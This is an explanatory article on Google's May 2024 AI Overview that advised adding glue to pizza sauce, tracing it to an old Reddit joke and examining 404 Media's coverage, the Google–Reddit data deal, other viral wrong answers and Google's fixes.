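# 404 Media's report on Google's glue-on-pizza answer and the Reddit joke behind it

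## What did Google's AI say about pizza, and what did 404 Media report?

In May 2024, Google told people who asked how to stop cheese sliding off their pizza to add glue to the sauce. The advice appeared in an AI Overview, the AI-written summary that Google shows above its ordinary search results. On the day the answer began to spread, users of the social network X pointed to its likely source, a joke posted on the discussion site Reddit 11 years earlier. The news site 404 Media then reported the story and linked it to the roughly $60 million a year that Google was reportedly paying Reddit for data. The glue answer became the most famous mistake of the feature's first weeks. The wording almost certainly came from the Reddit joke, but it is harder to establish how it got into Google's answer, and a lot of the coverage treated these as the same question.

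Google began testing AI-written search results in May 2023 with people who opted in, and in March 2024 it extended the test to a small share of US users who had not, according to *The Impact of AI Search on the Online Content Ecosystem* (2026). It launched the feature, called AI Overviews, across the US on 14 May 2024. In *Generative AI in Search*, Elizabeth Reid (2024), Google's vice president for Search, announced that hundreds of millions of people would have the summaries that week and that Google expected to reach more than a billion by the end of the year. The summaries are written by a version of Gemini, Google's large language model (a program that learns from huge amounts of text and then produces its own). A typical AI Overview is a few sentences long, with links to web pages underneath. Google labelled the feature experimental but switched it on for everyone, as Gizmodo's *Google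 Search Is Now a Giant Hallucination* complained.

Reddit is a huge collection of forums where mostly pseudonymous users post and vote one another's comments up or down. People once thought of it mainly as a rowdy place for arguments. By 2025, when the Columbia Journalism Review published *Reddit Is Winning the AI Game*, it had become a major supplier of text to AI companies. Its agreement with Google dates from February 2024, and Fortune (2024) put the value at roughly $60 million.

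404 Media is much smaller. Four journalists who had worked at Motherboard, Vice's technology section, founded it in August 2023. They own it and rely on readers to pay for it. In their founding statement they promised to be "irreverent" and also to do "very serious work", and the glue story is quite irreverent. Jason Koebler, one of the four and formerly Motherboard's editor-in-chief, wrote it.

### From a search to a headline

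The search was "cheese not sticking to pizza". Know Your Meme's *Google Search AI Overviews*, an entry in an online encyclopedia of internet jokes, has a screenshot of the answer. The AI Overview first listed reasonable causes for cheese sliding off: too much sauce, too much cheese, or "thickened sauce". Its first suggested fix was to mix cheese into the sauce, and the same bullet point suggested adding "about 1/8 cup of non-toxic glue" for more tackiness. Advice to let the pizza cool followed, in the same layout and tone as the glue suggestion. Daring Fireball's *Linked List* (2024), a technology blog, also objected to mixing the cheese into the sauce, on the grounds that nobody does that either.

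On Wednesday 22 May an X user with the handle @heavenrend posted the answer, and the post drew more than 106,000 likes in two days. The same day another X user, Peter Yang, posted the answer with a picture of the Reddit comment. Yang's is the earliest dated post known to show the two together. Yang wrote that "it turns out" the source was an 11-year-old comment, which doesn't establish whether Yang found the comment or learned of it from someone else. On 23 May Kurt Opsahl made the same connection on X, in a message preserved in a repost at Downes.ca. A Reddit user also announced in a post that Google's AI had picked up the comment, according to The Daily Dot's *Google’s news AI search pulls answers from decade-old Reddit troll post*, and people then filled the old thread with other bad answers they had got from Google.

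Other outlets followed within a day. At midday on 23 May, Morris (2024) reported in Fortune's *Google's AI search wants you to glue cheese to your pizza* that the advice seemed to come from a joke by the Reddit user "fucksmith", a name Morris called unfit for a family financial publication. By 24 May, BGR's *Maybe Google Search AI is right, and I should put glue* (2024) had printed the comment in full. Katie Notopoulos of Business Insider baked a glue pizza, and Pixel Envy's *Google's A.I. Answers Said to Put Glue in Pizza* covered her experiment alongside a quotation from Koebler.

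Koebler's article was out by 24 May, when Boing Boing quoted from it. Social media users had already matched the Reddit comment to Google's answer. Boing Boing's writer credited "online sleuths" with the match, and Landymore, in *The Reason That Google’s AI Suggests Using Glue on Pizza* at the news site Futurism, credited "internet sleuths". Koebler brought the match to a wider audience, connected it to the Reddit deal and based an argument on it.

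### How close is the match?

The comment sits in a Reddit thread with the title "My cheese slides off the pizza too easily". Here is how it compares with the answer in the screenshot:

| | Reddit comment | AI Overview, May 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Amount | "about 1/8 cup" | "about 1/8 cup" |
| Substance | "Elmer's glue", or any glue "as long as it's non-toxic" | "non-toxic glue" |
| Method | mix it "in with the sauce" | add it "to the sauce" |
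| Purpose | "a little extra tackiness" | "more tackiness" |
| Side effect | "a little unique flavor" | none given |

The match on "non-toxic" is weak evidence, since almost anyone who recommended glue as food would think to add it. The amount is stronger evidence, because most cooks would write "two tablespoons" instead of an eighth of a cup. "Tackiness" falls in between, since it is an unusual word in a recipe but a natural one for glue.

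As an illustration with invented numbers, suppose a writer who had already decided to put glue on a pizza would choose 1/8 cup one time in ten, specify "non-toxic" nine times in ten, and use the word "tackiness" one time in five. If those choices are independent, all three turn up together in 0.1 × 0.9 × 0.2 = 0.018 of cases, a little under 2 percent. The calculation leaves out the decision to use glue at all, which is by far the least likely step.

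A second version of the answer is stronger evidence that the advice came from the Reddit comment. Google's system does not always produce the same words for the same search, and a report from The Verge, which beSpacific's *Google promised a better search experience* reproduces, quotes an answer that said to mix "about 1/8 cup of Elmer's glue in with the sauce". Those ten words appear in the same order in the Reddit comment. The answer in Popular Science's *Google’s AI Overview tells you to eat glue* also mentions Elmer's, so coincidence is not a serious explanation. The whole thing was not a doctored screenshot either, since Gizmodo got a glue-pizza answer directly from Google and The Verge's reporter found the advice still appearing at the time of writing.

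The match doesn't show how the comment reached Google's answer. The wording would look much the same whether Google's system fetched the Reddit thread during the search, found the comment copied on another page, or reproduced it from the model's training text.

Landymore thought the comment was "almost certainly" a joke, and its line about the "unique flavor" is hard to read any other way. Its author did not answer The Daily Dot's questions, so the evidence is the text itself. People in the thread do not seem to have been much impressed by it. The top comment, from a user called rotzak, was "Too much sauce, bro," and the glue comment had eight upvotes at the time.

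Landymore teased Google's AI for copying the wrong comment when the right one was just above it. That is slightly unfair, because the AI Overview listed too much sauce as the first cause. The answer included both the sensible explanation and the joke, without distinguishing between them.

### What Koebler made of it

Koebler wrote 404 Media's *Google Is Paying Reddit $60 Million for Fucksmith*, a short, angry piece of commentary. Anyone can read the first three paragraphs, and the rest requires a free sign-up. Koebler opens with the "complete destruction of Google Search" and accuses Google of wrecking the livelihoods of people who make websites. 404 Media's owners make their living from their own website, so Koebler has a stake in the matter and hardly hides it.

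The report's most solid claim is that AI Overviews are made from things people once posted. Koebler wrote that Google's AI is not a "magical fountain of new knowledge" but "reassembled content", which Google scraped indiscriminately and sometimes "remixed" until it looked new. This is plainly right about the glue sentence, and more accurate than some of the other coverage. BGR's writer treated the answer as a hallucination, the usual word for a language model making something up, but a person had made this up as a joke. If anything, Koebler went slightly too far by calling the answer the "verbatim wisdom" of its author. The widely shared version is a paraphrase, so Morris's "almost word for word" is more accurate.

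The paraphrase also made the joke harder to recognize. On Reddit, a reader could see a silly username, a handful of votes, a better answer higher up and a remark about flavor. The AI Overview kept the measurement and left out all of those clues. Digital Trends' *Google just broke search* complained that the feature "treats every source like it's Wikipedia", which describes the effect well. Still, one traced sentence is weak evidence for a claim about everything Google's AI produces. Nobody seems to have traced the odd advice to mix cheese into the sauce, which may have no single author.

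Koebler's next claim, that such posts are "poisoning" Google's AI, is weaker. In computer security, poisoning a model's data means deliberately planting bad material in it. The 11-year-old comment cannot have been planted to mislead AI Overviews, because they didn't exist when it was written. The Daily Dot's reporter made the same point, writing that the comment "couldn't have been an intentional troll from the past". There were real attempts by 2024. In February, Reddit users plotted to feed fake posts to AI systems after hearing about the deal with Google. Koebler also knew about deliberate manipulation. A month earlier, he had reported on services that "poison Reddit threads with AI-generated posts" for promotion, in an article that Nieman Lab's *What We're Reading* excerpted.

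Koebler took the word "poisoned" from a joke. When Google and Reddit announced their agreement, people quipped that Reddit's worst posts would leave Google's AI "poisoned", and the article presents the glue answer as the joke coming true. The word is fine when used loosely, but it hides the fact that planted posts and jokes call for different defences. Google can look for planted posts by checking for suspicious accounts and sudden campaigns. Those checks would miss a sincere-looking joke that an ordinary user posted a decade ago, which the system can only catch by recognising that somebody is kidding. The hosts of the site's podcast returned to the subject on 29 May in 404 Media's *Google Somehow Got Even More Shit* (2024), where, according to the show notes, Koebler explains "the supply chain of data". That phrase describes what happened better, since a supply chain can deliver something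 bad without anyone having tampered with it.

Koebler called the episode an indictment of Google's AI and "not of Reddit or of the internet's shitposters" (people who post nonsense for fun). This seems right, at least about who is responsible for the glue answer. The comment had been on Reddit for 11 years as a bad joke among other comments, and it became cooking advice only when Google's system moved it to the top of a results page.

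The article also criticizes Reddit. In a passage that Boing Boing quoted, it says the company began charging for its Data API (the structured feed through which software can read posts and comments), held out through weeks of user protests, and then sold access to Google while its users and unpaid moderators got "nothing". At the time, Reddit's chief executive, Steve Huffman, was advertising the site's archive as "authentic, relevant, and always up-to-date human conversations". Reddit bears some responsibility for the results because it sold old jokes under that description, even if it didn't choose which ones Google showed.

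Google told reporters that the mistakes came from very uncommon searches. In Platformer's *Google's AI search setback*, Casey Newton accepted that explanation for some of the mistakes but not for the pizza answer. How to get cheese to stick to pizza is a straightforward search question, and Newton thought the older version of Google had handled such questions just fine. Newton also pointed out that Google could have introduced AI Overviews for a few narrow categories of question instead of releasing them more broadly.

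## How did an old joke reach the answer, and did the Reddit deal put it there?

A Reddit comment can shape an AI Overview through training data or through retrieval. Training data is the text a language model learns from before anyone asks it a question. Retrieval means fetching web pages during a search so that the model can base its answer on them. Retrieval is much more likely to explain the glue answer, and Google has more or less admitted it. The Reddit deal is a separate matter, because Google could have used either route without it.

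### Training data or retrieval?

The most detailed public description of both comes from an antitrust case. In September 2025 the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia (2025) decided what Google must do about its illegal monopoly in search, and the ruling includes several pages, based on testimony, on how language models work. A developer "pre-trains" a model by exposing it to a huge amount of text, mostly public web pages, and adjusting the model until it predicts the next word well. Google pre-trains Gemini on the Google Common Corpus, a collection of text it scraped from the web. That collection could easily have included an old public Reddit thread.

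It would still be odd for the model to reproduce the comment from its training data. The court found that language models are reasonably accurate about things that come up often in their training data, struggle with lesser-known material and cannot store text in a "lossless way". The glue comment was obscure, with eight upvotes. Models do sometimes reproduce rare passages, especially widely copied ones, so the close match doesn't rule out training data as the source. But it would be less surprising for the model to copy the exact measurement from a page it had just received than to recall it from training.

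Google gave a similar account in a blog post about two weeks after the launch. It said that AI Overviews are "not simply generating an output based on training data". The model works with Google's ranking systems, finds results in Google's index (its database of web pages) and is supposed to show only information that "top web results" back up. The post conceded that some answers had featured "sarcastic or troll-y content from discussion forums", and gave glue on pizza as an example of the unhelpful advice that forums can produce.

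Google had a reason to like this explanation, since it let the company argue that AI Overviews generally don't "hallucinate". But only Google can look up which pages its system fetched. The post doesn't name Reddit or the comment, so the system might have fetched a copy of the joke from another site, though that would still be retrieval.

### The pizza search, step by step

Eddy Cue of Apple gave the court a simple description of retrieval: the system finds the ten or so results that a person would normally see, and the model "reads all of those 10 links" before it answers. Google has not published a record of what its system fetched for "cheese not sticking to pizza". Going by the general method, the search would have run roughly like this:

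1. The user types the query. A chatbot often has to turn a conversation into a search at this point, but here the user had already written one.
2. The system looks for candidate pages in the index and ranks them. The Reddit thread was a strong candidate, because its title, "My cheese slides off the pizza too easily", describes the same problem in different words.
3. The system selects the passages that seem most relevant to the query. The glue comment would probably do well here. It offers an ingredient, an amount, a method and a reason, while the thread's top comment, "Too much sauce, bro," offers a cause and nothing else.
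4. The language model receives the query and the selected passages, with an instruction to use them, and writes a summary. It can combine several pages, which is probably how glue ended up in the same list as letting the pizza cool.
5. Google adds links to web pages. A link tells the reader which page Google associates with the answer, though not which sentence the model copied.

Tying a model's answer to retrieved pages in this way is called grounding. A witness quoted in the ruling defined it as anchoring a model's output "on factual information or [an] external database". Reddit is an external database, so an answer based on a Reddit joke can meet this definition without being factual.

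Google may also do the searching with something more limited than ordinary Google Search. Google's Elizabeth Reid testified that the company grounds its Gemini models with FastSearch, which produces a short ranked list of results. FastSearch is quicker than ordinary Search because it retrieves fewer documents, and the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia found that its results are lower in quality. If the model gets fewer documents, a joke among them counts for more, because one passage out of three is a much larger share of the model's material than one out of ten.

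FastSearch relies on signals from a ranking system called RankEmbed. Judge Amit Mehta's opinion in *United States v. Google LLC* (2025), an edited version of the same ruling, explains that Google trained RankEmbed on search logs and scores from human raters. RankEmbed handles ordinary language well, so it can find a good document even when the query lacks some of the relevant terms. It should therefore be good at matching "not sticking" to "slides off", but a close match in meaning doesn't show whether the person who wrote the page was serious.

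FastSearch might explain the glue answer. Search Engine Land's *Google FastSearch*, a guide for search marketers, states that FastSearch powers AI Overviews and that this is why they occasionally show questionable content. The guide may be right, but it combines two separate findings. The ruling connects FastSearch to "Gemini models" and notes separately that AI Overviews use a branch of the Gemini family.

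A bigger problem is that Reid's testimony describes Google's systems as of 2025, which may have been different in May 2024. Google's blog post from that month described AI Overviews as integrated with its "core web ranking systems", which sounds more like full Search. FastSearch could plausibly let a weak page through, but there is no evidence that the glue comment got through that way.

### Why the joke came out straight

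Retrieval explains how the model got the comment, but not why it repeated a suggestion that any adult would recognize as a joke.

The joke reached the answer partly because these systems are built to treat what they retrieve as fact. A witness told the court that Microsoft's AI products treat search results this way, so the quality of the results directly affects the quality of the answers. The reason for the design applies to Google too. The court gave the example of a model whose training data ends in October 2024, which can answer a question about Taylor Swift's 2025 engagement only by accepting what a newer page says. A model that accepts that page will also accept the joke about glue unless something else stops it.

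Gemini's training data must contain plenty of text from which a model could work out that glue is not food. In principle, Google could have had the model use that knowledge to check the retrieved advice, which is the check the pizza answer needed. But people usually discuss grounding as a way to correct the model using the web. A Google document that the court cited describes it as a way for a model to "validate its responses" and fact-check information.

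Deadpan jokes are harder to detect because a deadpan reply to a cooking question looks like cooking advice. The glue comment is on topic, includes a measurement, and addresses the obvious safety worry by specifying non-toxic glue. If Google's system passed along only the comment's text, the model also lacked the username and the votes.

### What Google bought from Reddit

Google and Reddit announced their deal on 22 February 2024, the same day Reddit filed to go public. Google said in *An expanded partnership with Reddit* that it now had access to Reddit's Data API, which delivers posts and comments in real time. Google could use the feed to "display, train on, and otherwise use" Reddit's content, and it promised "more content-forward displays of Reddit information" in its products. In return, Reddit became a Google customer and planned to use Google's Vertex AI service to improve search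 on its own site.

The deal covered old Reddit posts as well as new ones, so the real-time feed could include an 11-year-old comment. Reddit's statement about the deal, quoted by CoinGeek, refers to "the vast corpus of existing content on Reddit".

Google's announcement gives no price. The figure of about $60 million a year came from anonymous sources, and Fortune still called it "reported" the day after the announcement, in Robison's *Reddit’s reported $60 million data deal with Google may be the answer* (2024). Reddit's share-offering filing gave only a combined total of $203 million for all the companies that license its data, under contracts lasting two to three years.

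The two figures are compatible. At $60 million a year, Google would pay $120 million over two years, or 59 percent of the total, and $180 million over three years, or 89 percent. Three years seems more likely, because analysts at RBC Capital Markets put the renewal date in early 2027, according to MT Newswires' *Reddit May Benefit From Google AI Search Changes, RBC Says* (2026). That the figures are compatible doesn't confirm the $60 million, but if that figure is right, Google accounted for most of Reddit's licensing business at the time.

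### Did the deal put the comment in the answer?

Koebler writes in 404 Media that the glue answer shows "exactly what Google is paying Reddit $60 million annually for". Readers could take this as a joke about value for money or as an explanation of how the comment got into the answer. As a joke it is fair, because Google agreed to pay Reddit for a body of text that included this comment.

The Reddit deal explains the answer only if Google was paying Reddit for this kind of use and had the feed in time. The comment must also have reached the answer through that feed, and Google must have had no other easy way of getting the comment.

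There is good evidence that Google paid Reddit, though the amount comes from anonymous sources, and the terms clearly cover showing Reddit content in Google's products. The deal also came early enough that it could have supplied the joke. Google had access to the Data API when it announced the deal, and it launched AI Overviews across the US 82 days later.

No public evidence shows that the licensed feed supplied the comment. The closest evidence is a definition in the antitrust case, where the plaintiffs described Google's search index as including material "gathered from data feeds, or collected via partnerships" as well as pages from the open web. So a partner's feed might well supply search results, but the passage doesn't mention Reddit. The plaintiffs also wrote the definition broadly because they wanted Google to share as much as possible, and Mehta removed the part about feeds and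 partnerships from the final order.

Google had also promised that the feed would bring "enhanced signals" to help it understand Reddit content and use it in "the most accurate and relevant ways". If the feed supplied the glue comment, those signals did little to help Google understand it. This is only weak evidence against the feed being the source, since a new system can easily fail to use the information it has.

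Google didn't need the deal to get the comment, which is the most serious problem for the explanation. The thread was on the public web, where Google's crawler (the software that visits pages and copies them into the index) could read it. Google said in its announcement that the deal did not change how it indexed, trained on or showed pages that anyone can crawl. Google has an interest in saying so, because it would not want to imply that it needs a license for everything it crawls. But other search engines were showing Reddit results in May 2024 without any such deal. The glue answer would probably have appeared even if Google had never paid Reddit.

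A weaker claim is more plausible, that the deal gave Google a reason to show people Reddit posts, because Google had paid for the content and promised to display it more prominently. The Columbia Journalism Review argues that Reddit's licensing deals make it appear more often, and cites data from the analytics firm Profound in which AI Overviews cited Reddit more than any other website between August 2024 and June 2025.

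The same article, though, describes a change to Google's ranking that favored forums. Reddit's readership rose from 132 million visitors in August 2023 to 346 million in April 2024, and about six of those eight months came before the deal. The deal therefore can't be the whole reason for Reddit's prominence. The ranking change and the deal may have had the same cause. Google had noticed that people were increasingly using its search engine to find things on Reddit, and it cited this as a reason for the partnership when announcing it.

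### The deal since May 2024

Koebler's link became more plausible about a month after the glue answer. Websites use a file called robots.txt to specify which pages crawlers may visit, and around 25 June 2024 Reddit changed its file to disallow all crawlers. 404 Media's *Google Is the Only Search Engine That Works on Reddit Now* reported that Bing, DuckDuckGo and Mojeek were no longer returning full results from Reddit.

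The programmer Simon Willison looked at the file through one of Google's testing tools and seemed to get a different version, which suggests that Reddit had made an exception for Google. Willison wrote in *Google is the only search engine that works on Reddit now* (2024) that the deal was likely the reason, though nobody had confirmed it. If it was, Google's access to Reddit did depend on a business relationship from that summer. There would then be a stronger case that Google had paid for a Reddit joke that reached an AI Overview in 2025 than that it had paid for the glue comment.

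By September 2025 Reddit wanted better terms. Bloomberg's *Reddit in Talks to Strike Next AI Content Pact With Google* (2025) described early talks about a deeper integration with Google's AI products, in which Google would encourage its users to contribute actively to Reddit. The idea makes sense for Reddit, because people who get their answer from a summary have less reason to visit the site, and without visitors Reddit would have no new posts to license.

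In July 2026 the Wall Street Journal reported that Reddit's leaders were questioning whether the licensing deal with Google still served the company. Quartz (2026) connected their doubts to the traffic that websites lose when Google's AI answers questions directly. EMARKETER's *Reddit reportedly weighs ending Google content licensing deal* quoted Reddit as saying only that it was "focusing on doing what's best for Reddit", and described the possible cutoff as one on AI training. If the glue comment reached the answer through retrieval, a cutoff limited to training would do little to prevent similar mistakes, because Google's system could still fetch the same thread.

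Investors had hoped for more licensing money. When Reddit announced no new data deals with its results that summer, its shares had their worst fall ever, according to The Straits Times' *Reddit stock rout on lack of AI deals* (2026).

On 29 October 2026 Reddit announced that it would close off more of the site by becoming a mainly logged-in service, starting with a test outside the US before the end of the year. Fischer (2026) reported in *Reddit moves to logged-in experience as AI eats search* that the chief executive, Steve Huffman, wanted to stop bots from scraping the site, improve the service and sell better-targeted advertising. Reddit said that most unauthorized scraping is of pages people can see without an account.

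The change could eventually make it harder for Google to get Reddit's posts without paying, but it hasn't yet. People who arrive from a search engine will still be able to see the post they clicked on, so Reddit will presumably have to leave those pages open to Google's crawler. Reddit also plans to keep licensing its content. In the third quarter of 2026, its revenue was $847 million from ads and $48 million from everything else, including the licenses. As of early December 2026, neither company had announced that it would renew or end the Google deal.

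## Which other wrong answers were real, and how did Google explain them?

The glue answer spread alongside dozens of other absurd answers in late May 2024, some of which were fakes. Because anyone can edit a screenshot, the best evidence that an answer was real is that a reporter ran the search and got it. NBC News' *Glue on pizza?* reproduced several of the viral answers. The Associated Press (2024) got a strange new answer by asking its own question, and Proof News' *Lessons from Google's AI Mistakes* tested examples before publishing them. Other answers never got this kind of check. A CNBC story that ran as Business Today's *Google Criticised As AI Overview Makes Errors Saying Obama Is Muslim* (2024) relies on users' screenshots for its examples.

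| Answer | Apparent source | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Eat at least one small rock a day | Satire from The Onion | Real: Platformer got a similar answer, and Google admitted it |
| Barack Obama was a Muslim president | A book chapter about the false theory | Real: NBC News got a similar answer, and Google promised to act |
| Andrew Johnson earned 14 degrees from the University of Wisconsin | A joke article for alumni | Real: Proof News checked it |
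| Elephants have two feet | Unknown | Real: NBC News reproduced it |
| Astronauts met cats on the moon | Unknown | Real: the Associated Press got it directly |
| Staring at the sun for 5 to 15 minutes is healthy | WebMD, according to the answer | Screenshot only |
| Jump off the Golden Gate Bridge to treat depression | A Reddit user, according to the screenshot | Fake, according to Google |
| Smoke two or three cigarettes a day while pregnant | "Doctors", according to the screenshot | Fake, according to Google |
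| It is always safe to leave a dog in a hot car | Lyrics to a Beatles song that doesn't exist | Fake, according to Google |

### Eating rocks

When someone searched "how many rocks should i eat", Google answered that geologists at UC Berkeley recommend at least one small rock a day because rocks contain minerals and vitamins that help digestion. Google added that "some say" eating pebbles regularly is a bad idea because they can get stuck in the large intestine. Gruber (2024), who writes Daring Fireball, quoted the answer at length. The system had apparently combined a joke with a sensible page and presented them as two sides of a debate.

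The joke came from The Onion, a satirical newspaper. Its article quotes a Dr. Joseph Granger, who suggests hiding rocks in peanut butter or ice cream, and ends with several Americans in the hospital after trying to eat boulders. Google's answer linked to a copy on the website of ResFrac, a geological software company. ResFrac posted the copy, *Geologists Recommend Eating At Least One Small Rock Per Day* (2021), because The Onion had illustrated the article with a photo of a geophysicist who advises the company. In May 2024, ResFrac added a note beginning "Welcome to our AI visitors!" to the page.

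The copy made the joke harder for software to catch, though a person would still get it by the second sentence. Casey Newton suggested in Platformer that Google could make a lot of progress by removing The Onion from its news sources, but that wouldn't have excluded this page. The reprinted text doesn't name The Onion, and it was on the site of a real company with expertise in rocks.

### Answers that misread a real page

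In the Obama answer, by contrast, the AI Overview misrepresented a good source. Melanie Mitchell, an AI researcher at the Santa Fe Institute, asked Google how many Muslims had been president, and it answered that there had been one, Barack Hussein Obama. Obama is a Christian. Mitchell checked the cited source, a chapter in an academic book by historians, and told the Associated Press that the chapter only referred to the false theory.

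The Wisconsin answer is also partly a misreading. The alumni association had listed the graduation years of people who shared a president's name, and a subheading explained the joke. Google's answer attributed the degrees to the presidents themselves.

Proof News also found a more mundane error, in which an AI Overview put the average cost of commuting in San Francisco at $12,650.56 a year, or about $50 a day. The number came from a real study, but the study estimated the wages people lose through time spent commuting, not what they spend on fares. The reporter was far more worried about this kind of error than about glue, because people might believe it. That seems right, since a commuter could easily put $50 a day into a household budget, while hardly anyone needs a warning about glue.

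### The fakes, and who believed them

The three screenshots that Google called fake were more alarming than most of the real answers, and several news outlets repeated them. The New York Times' *Google's A.I. Search Errors Cause a Furor Online* (2024) originally treated the Golden Gate Bridge answer as real. The newspaper corrected the article on 24 May, after a Google spokeswoman said somebody had faked the result.

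The correction didn't spread widely. Four days later The New Daily (2024), an Australian news site, still listed the bridge answer among the advice users had received. Quartz reported the answer as fact, then two paragraphs later quoted Google's denial that it had appeared.

News outlets also repeated the other two fakes. Neowin's *Google's new AI Overviews in Search are already generating major factual errors* (2024) presented the hot-car answer as genuine and traced it to the imaginary Beatles song. WDEF's *Google AI Summaries Lead To Bizarre Results*, a short item from a local broadcaster, repeated the smoking answer and cited the Daily Mail. Harker was a little more careful in *People cannot believe how dangerously wrong new Google feature is* (2024), attributing the smoking answer to users and including Google's statement that some examples were doctored. The articles by Neowin, Quartz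 and Harker show no correction.

Only Google has the records that could settle whether these answers ever appeared, so the case against the screenshots depends heavily on the company's word. There is still little reason to doubt it. Google said that "those AI Overviews never appeared", and nobody seems to have disproved this, though a reporter could have done so by getting one of the answers from a search. People were also posting fake answers as jokes by then. NBC News noted that the musician Lil Nas X had posted a seemingly fake one about depression.

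Newton thought the fakes hardly mattered, since any screenshot seems plausible when a search engine recommends eating rocks. That explains why people believed them, but the outlets that reported them as real deserve more blame than he gives them. Telling a depressed person to jump off a bridge is much worse than giving a bad pizza tip, and Google had good reason to object when reporters falsely said it had done that.

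### What Google told reporters

Google's first defense was that hardly anyone asks these questions, a claim it weakened slightly with each statement. On 22 May it told The Daily Dot that bad answers about animals playing professional sports came from "extremely rare queries". In the statement that Morris printed the next day, Google called the viral examples "generally very uncommon queries". By 24 May it said only that "many" of them were uncommon, and added that it had also seen examples that were "doctored or that we couldn't reproduce".

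The last phrase groups doctored answers, which never existed, with answers that couldn't be reproduced. A real answer can be impossible to reproduce because the system doesn't always write the same thing twice and because Google was removing bad answers as they spread. The Decoder's *For some reason Google lets AI answer medical questions in search* describes an answer that recommended drinking urine to pass kidney stones. Google removed it after it went viral, but the tip still came up for similar searches. Someone who repeated only the original search might have concluded that the screenshot was fake.

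Google said the search behind the glue answer was rare too, telling NBC News that people don't often search for things like "cheese not sticking to pizza". That may be true of those exact words, but the problem is ordinary, and Koebler called it "a basic cooking question" in 404 Media.

Google blamed the bad answers on the questions being new or rare. Rarity affects how many people got bad advice, but it is a much weaker excuse for a product that Google promoted as a way to answer unusual questions. Pixel Envy's *Google Comments on Its Sloppy Summaries* gives the example of a Google demonstration in which a user asks for a week of cheap, microwavable meals for a student in a dorm, which is also something almost nobody types.

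The claim that the "vast majority" of answers were good is harder to test from outside, because screenshots of good answers are unlikely to go viral. When the Associated Press asked Google what to do about a snake bite, a biologist who specializes in reptiles called the answer "impressively thorough".

### Reid's explanations

On 30 May Elizabeth Reid published the blog post that acknowledged the glue answer. The post is more candid than the press statements. It gives several explanations for different mistakes, but most of those explanations don't apply to the pizza case.

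Reid first discussed nonsensical questions, with the example of how many rocks to eat. Practically nobody had asked Google that before the screenshots spread, and Reid invited readers to confirm this on Google Trends, a public tool that shows how often people search for something. The pizza question is a sensible one, and the post gives no search figures for it.

Google's next explanation was the "data void", a question on which the web has little reliable material. This fits the rocks answer well, because few serious writers have discussed how many rocks to eat a day, and a satirical page had almost no competition. Google wrote that the AI Overview "faithfully linked" to one of the only sites on the subject. But a data void explains only why the system found a bad page, not why Google showed a summary when it could have shown none.

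There was no data void about pizza, since the same Reddit thread held a sensible answer, as Landymore pointed out. Reid doesn't claim in the post that there was one. She attributes the glue answer to sarcasm and trolling on forums, which is accurate but doesn't explain why the system selected it over better advice on the same page.

Reid's last category was pages that the system had misinterpreted, which she said happened in a small number of cases. The Obama answer fits this category, but the glue answer mostly doesn't, because the system repeated the comment's instructions correctly and missed only that they were a joke.

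### Do AI Overviews "hallucinate"?

The post claims that AI Overviews "generally don't 'hallucinate'" or invent things as other products built on language models might. Reid had a point about the glue and rocks answers, which repeated jokes people had written. In *Some goofy results from 'AI Overviews' in Google Search*, Willison called this gullibility, which is a better name for it. The distinction matters because better sources would help a gullible system but wouldn't stop a system from inventing facts.

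Other answers from the same weeks look much more like invention. The moon answer claimed that Neil Armstrong said "one small step for man" because a cat had taken the step. A joke page could lie behind that, though the Associated Press didn't report one. The elephant answer contradicts itself by giving the animal two feet and then counting the toes on its front and back feet. In The Daily Dot's *Google's new AI search tool keeps claiming dogs play professional sports*, a reporter asks whether a dog has ever played in the National Hockey League, and Google answers yes and names Martin Pospisil, a man who plays for the Calgary Flames. Language Log's *AI Overview jokes* describes a request for chemical elements ending in "um" but not "ium" that produced different wrong answers on different tries, and it is hard to imagine a web page behind each of them.

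AARP's *Your Guide to the New Google Search Results* describes a later case in which people who searched for the nonemergency police line in Salem, Oregon, got the phone number of Melanie Mitchell's husband. The number appeared nowhere else on the internet, so Mitchell concluded that Google's AI had made it up. Straight Arrow News' *Users catch Google AI Overviews inventing fake facts* reported that Google has since acknowledged that hallucinations can occur.

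*Measuring Google AI Overviews* (2026) gives a rough idea of how common errors are, although it tested the feature about two years after Reid's post. Its software split 7,491 AI Overviews into 98,020 claims and compared each one with the linked pages. It rated 89 percent of the claims as consistent with those pages, 7 percent as missing from them, 2.7 percent as incorrect and 1.4 percent as ambiguous. Those figures are consistent with Reid's "generally", but AI Overviews contained about 13 claims on average, and 1.4 of them failed the check. That is a poor result for a feature that Google says it built to show "only" information that top results back up.

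The glue answer would pass a test like this if Reddit counted as a source, because the linked page does recommend glue. A system that doesn't hallucinate can still tell people to eat glue if its source recommends it.

### Two reassuring figures

Reid also wrote that, in Google's tests, AI Overviews were about as accurate as featured snippets, an older feature that shows a passage from one web page above the results. The post doesn't include an accuracy rate for either feature or a definition of an error, so readers can't tell from the comparison how often AI Overviews were wrong.

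The comparison is still partly valid, because Google's older features presented the same jokes as answers. After the Wisconsin AI Overview disappeared, Proof News still got a featured snippet that presented the alumni joke as fact. When NBC News repeated the pizza search after Google had removed the AI Overview, the top ordinary result was the Reddit thread, with the glue comment highlighted. Another ordinary result offered Microsoft Paint help from a Reddit user who advised pressing the "Flubblegorp" key.

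But those results showed readers where the advice came from. Tom's Hardware's *17 cringe-worthy Google AI answers demonstrate the problem* compares ordinary search to a librarian, perhaps a poor one, who hands over other people's views, while the views in an AI Overview seem to be Google's own. An Overview could therefore do more harm than an equally accurate search result, since readers have less reason to doubt it.

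Later evidence suggests that matching the accuracy of featured snippets may not be much of an achievement. *Auditing Google's AI Overviews and Featured Snippets* (Hu, Baumann and colleagues, 2025) examined 1,508 real searches about pregnancy and baby care. When an AI Overview and a featured snippet appeared on the same page, they were inconsistent 33 percent of the time. If at least one was wrong in each of those cases, their error rates would add up to at least 33 percent, or at least 16.5 percent each if they were equally accurate. Some inconsistencies are probably harmless, so the true figure could be lower.

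The other figure in Google's post is for content policy violations, which Google found on fewer than one in every 7 million unique queries that produced an AI Overview. Those policies cover material that is "potentially harmful, obscene, or otherwise violative", so wrong answers can fall outside them. The two-footed elephant and the $50 commute presumably don't count as violations, and Reid doesn't say whether the glue answer did.

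If AI Overviews appeared on 70 million unique queries and one in a hundred contained a factual mistake (both numbers are invented), 700,000 answers would be wrong. Google could still truthfully report fewer than ten violations.

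## Did Google's changes work?

Google's blog post of 30 May 2024, which acknowledged the glue answer, also announced repairs. Google said it had made "more than a dozen technical improvements" and described some of them:

- better detection of nonsensical queries, which shouldn't get an AI Overview at all
- less satire and humor in the answers
- less user-generated content, such as forum posts, in answers that could offer misleading advice
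- fewer AI Overviews for the kinds of query where they hadn't been helpful, with extra restrictions on health questions

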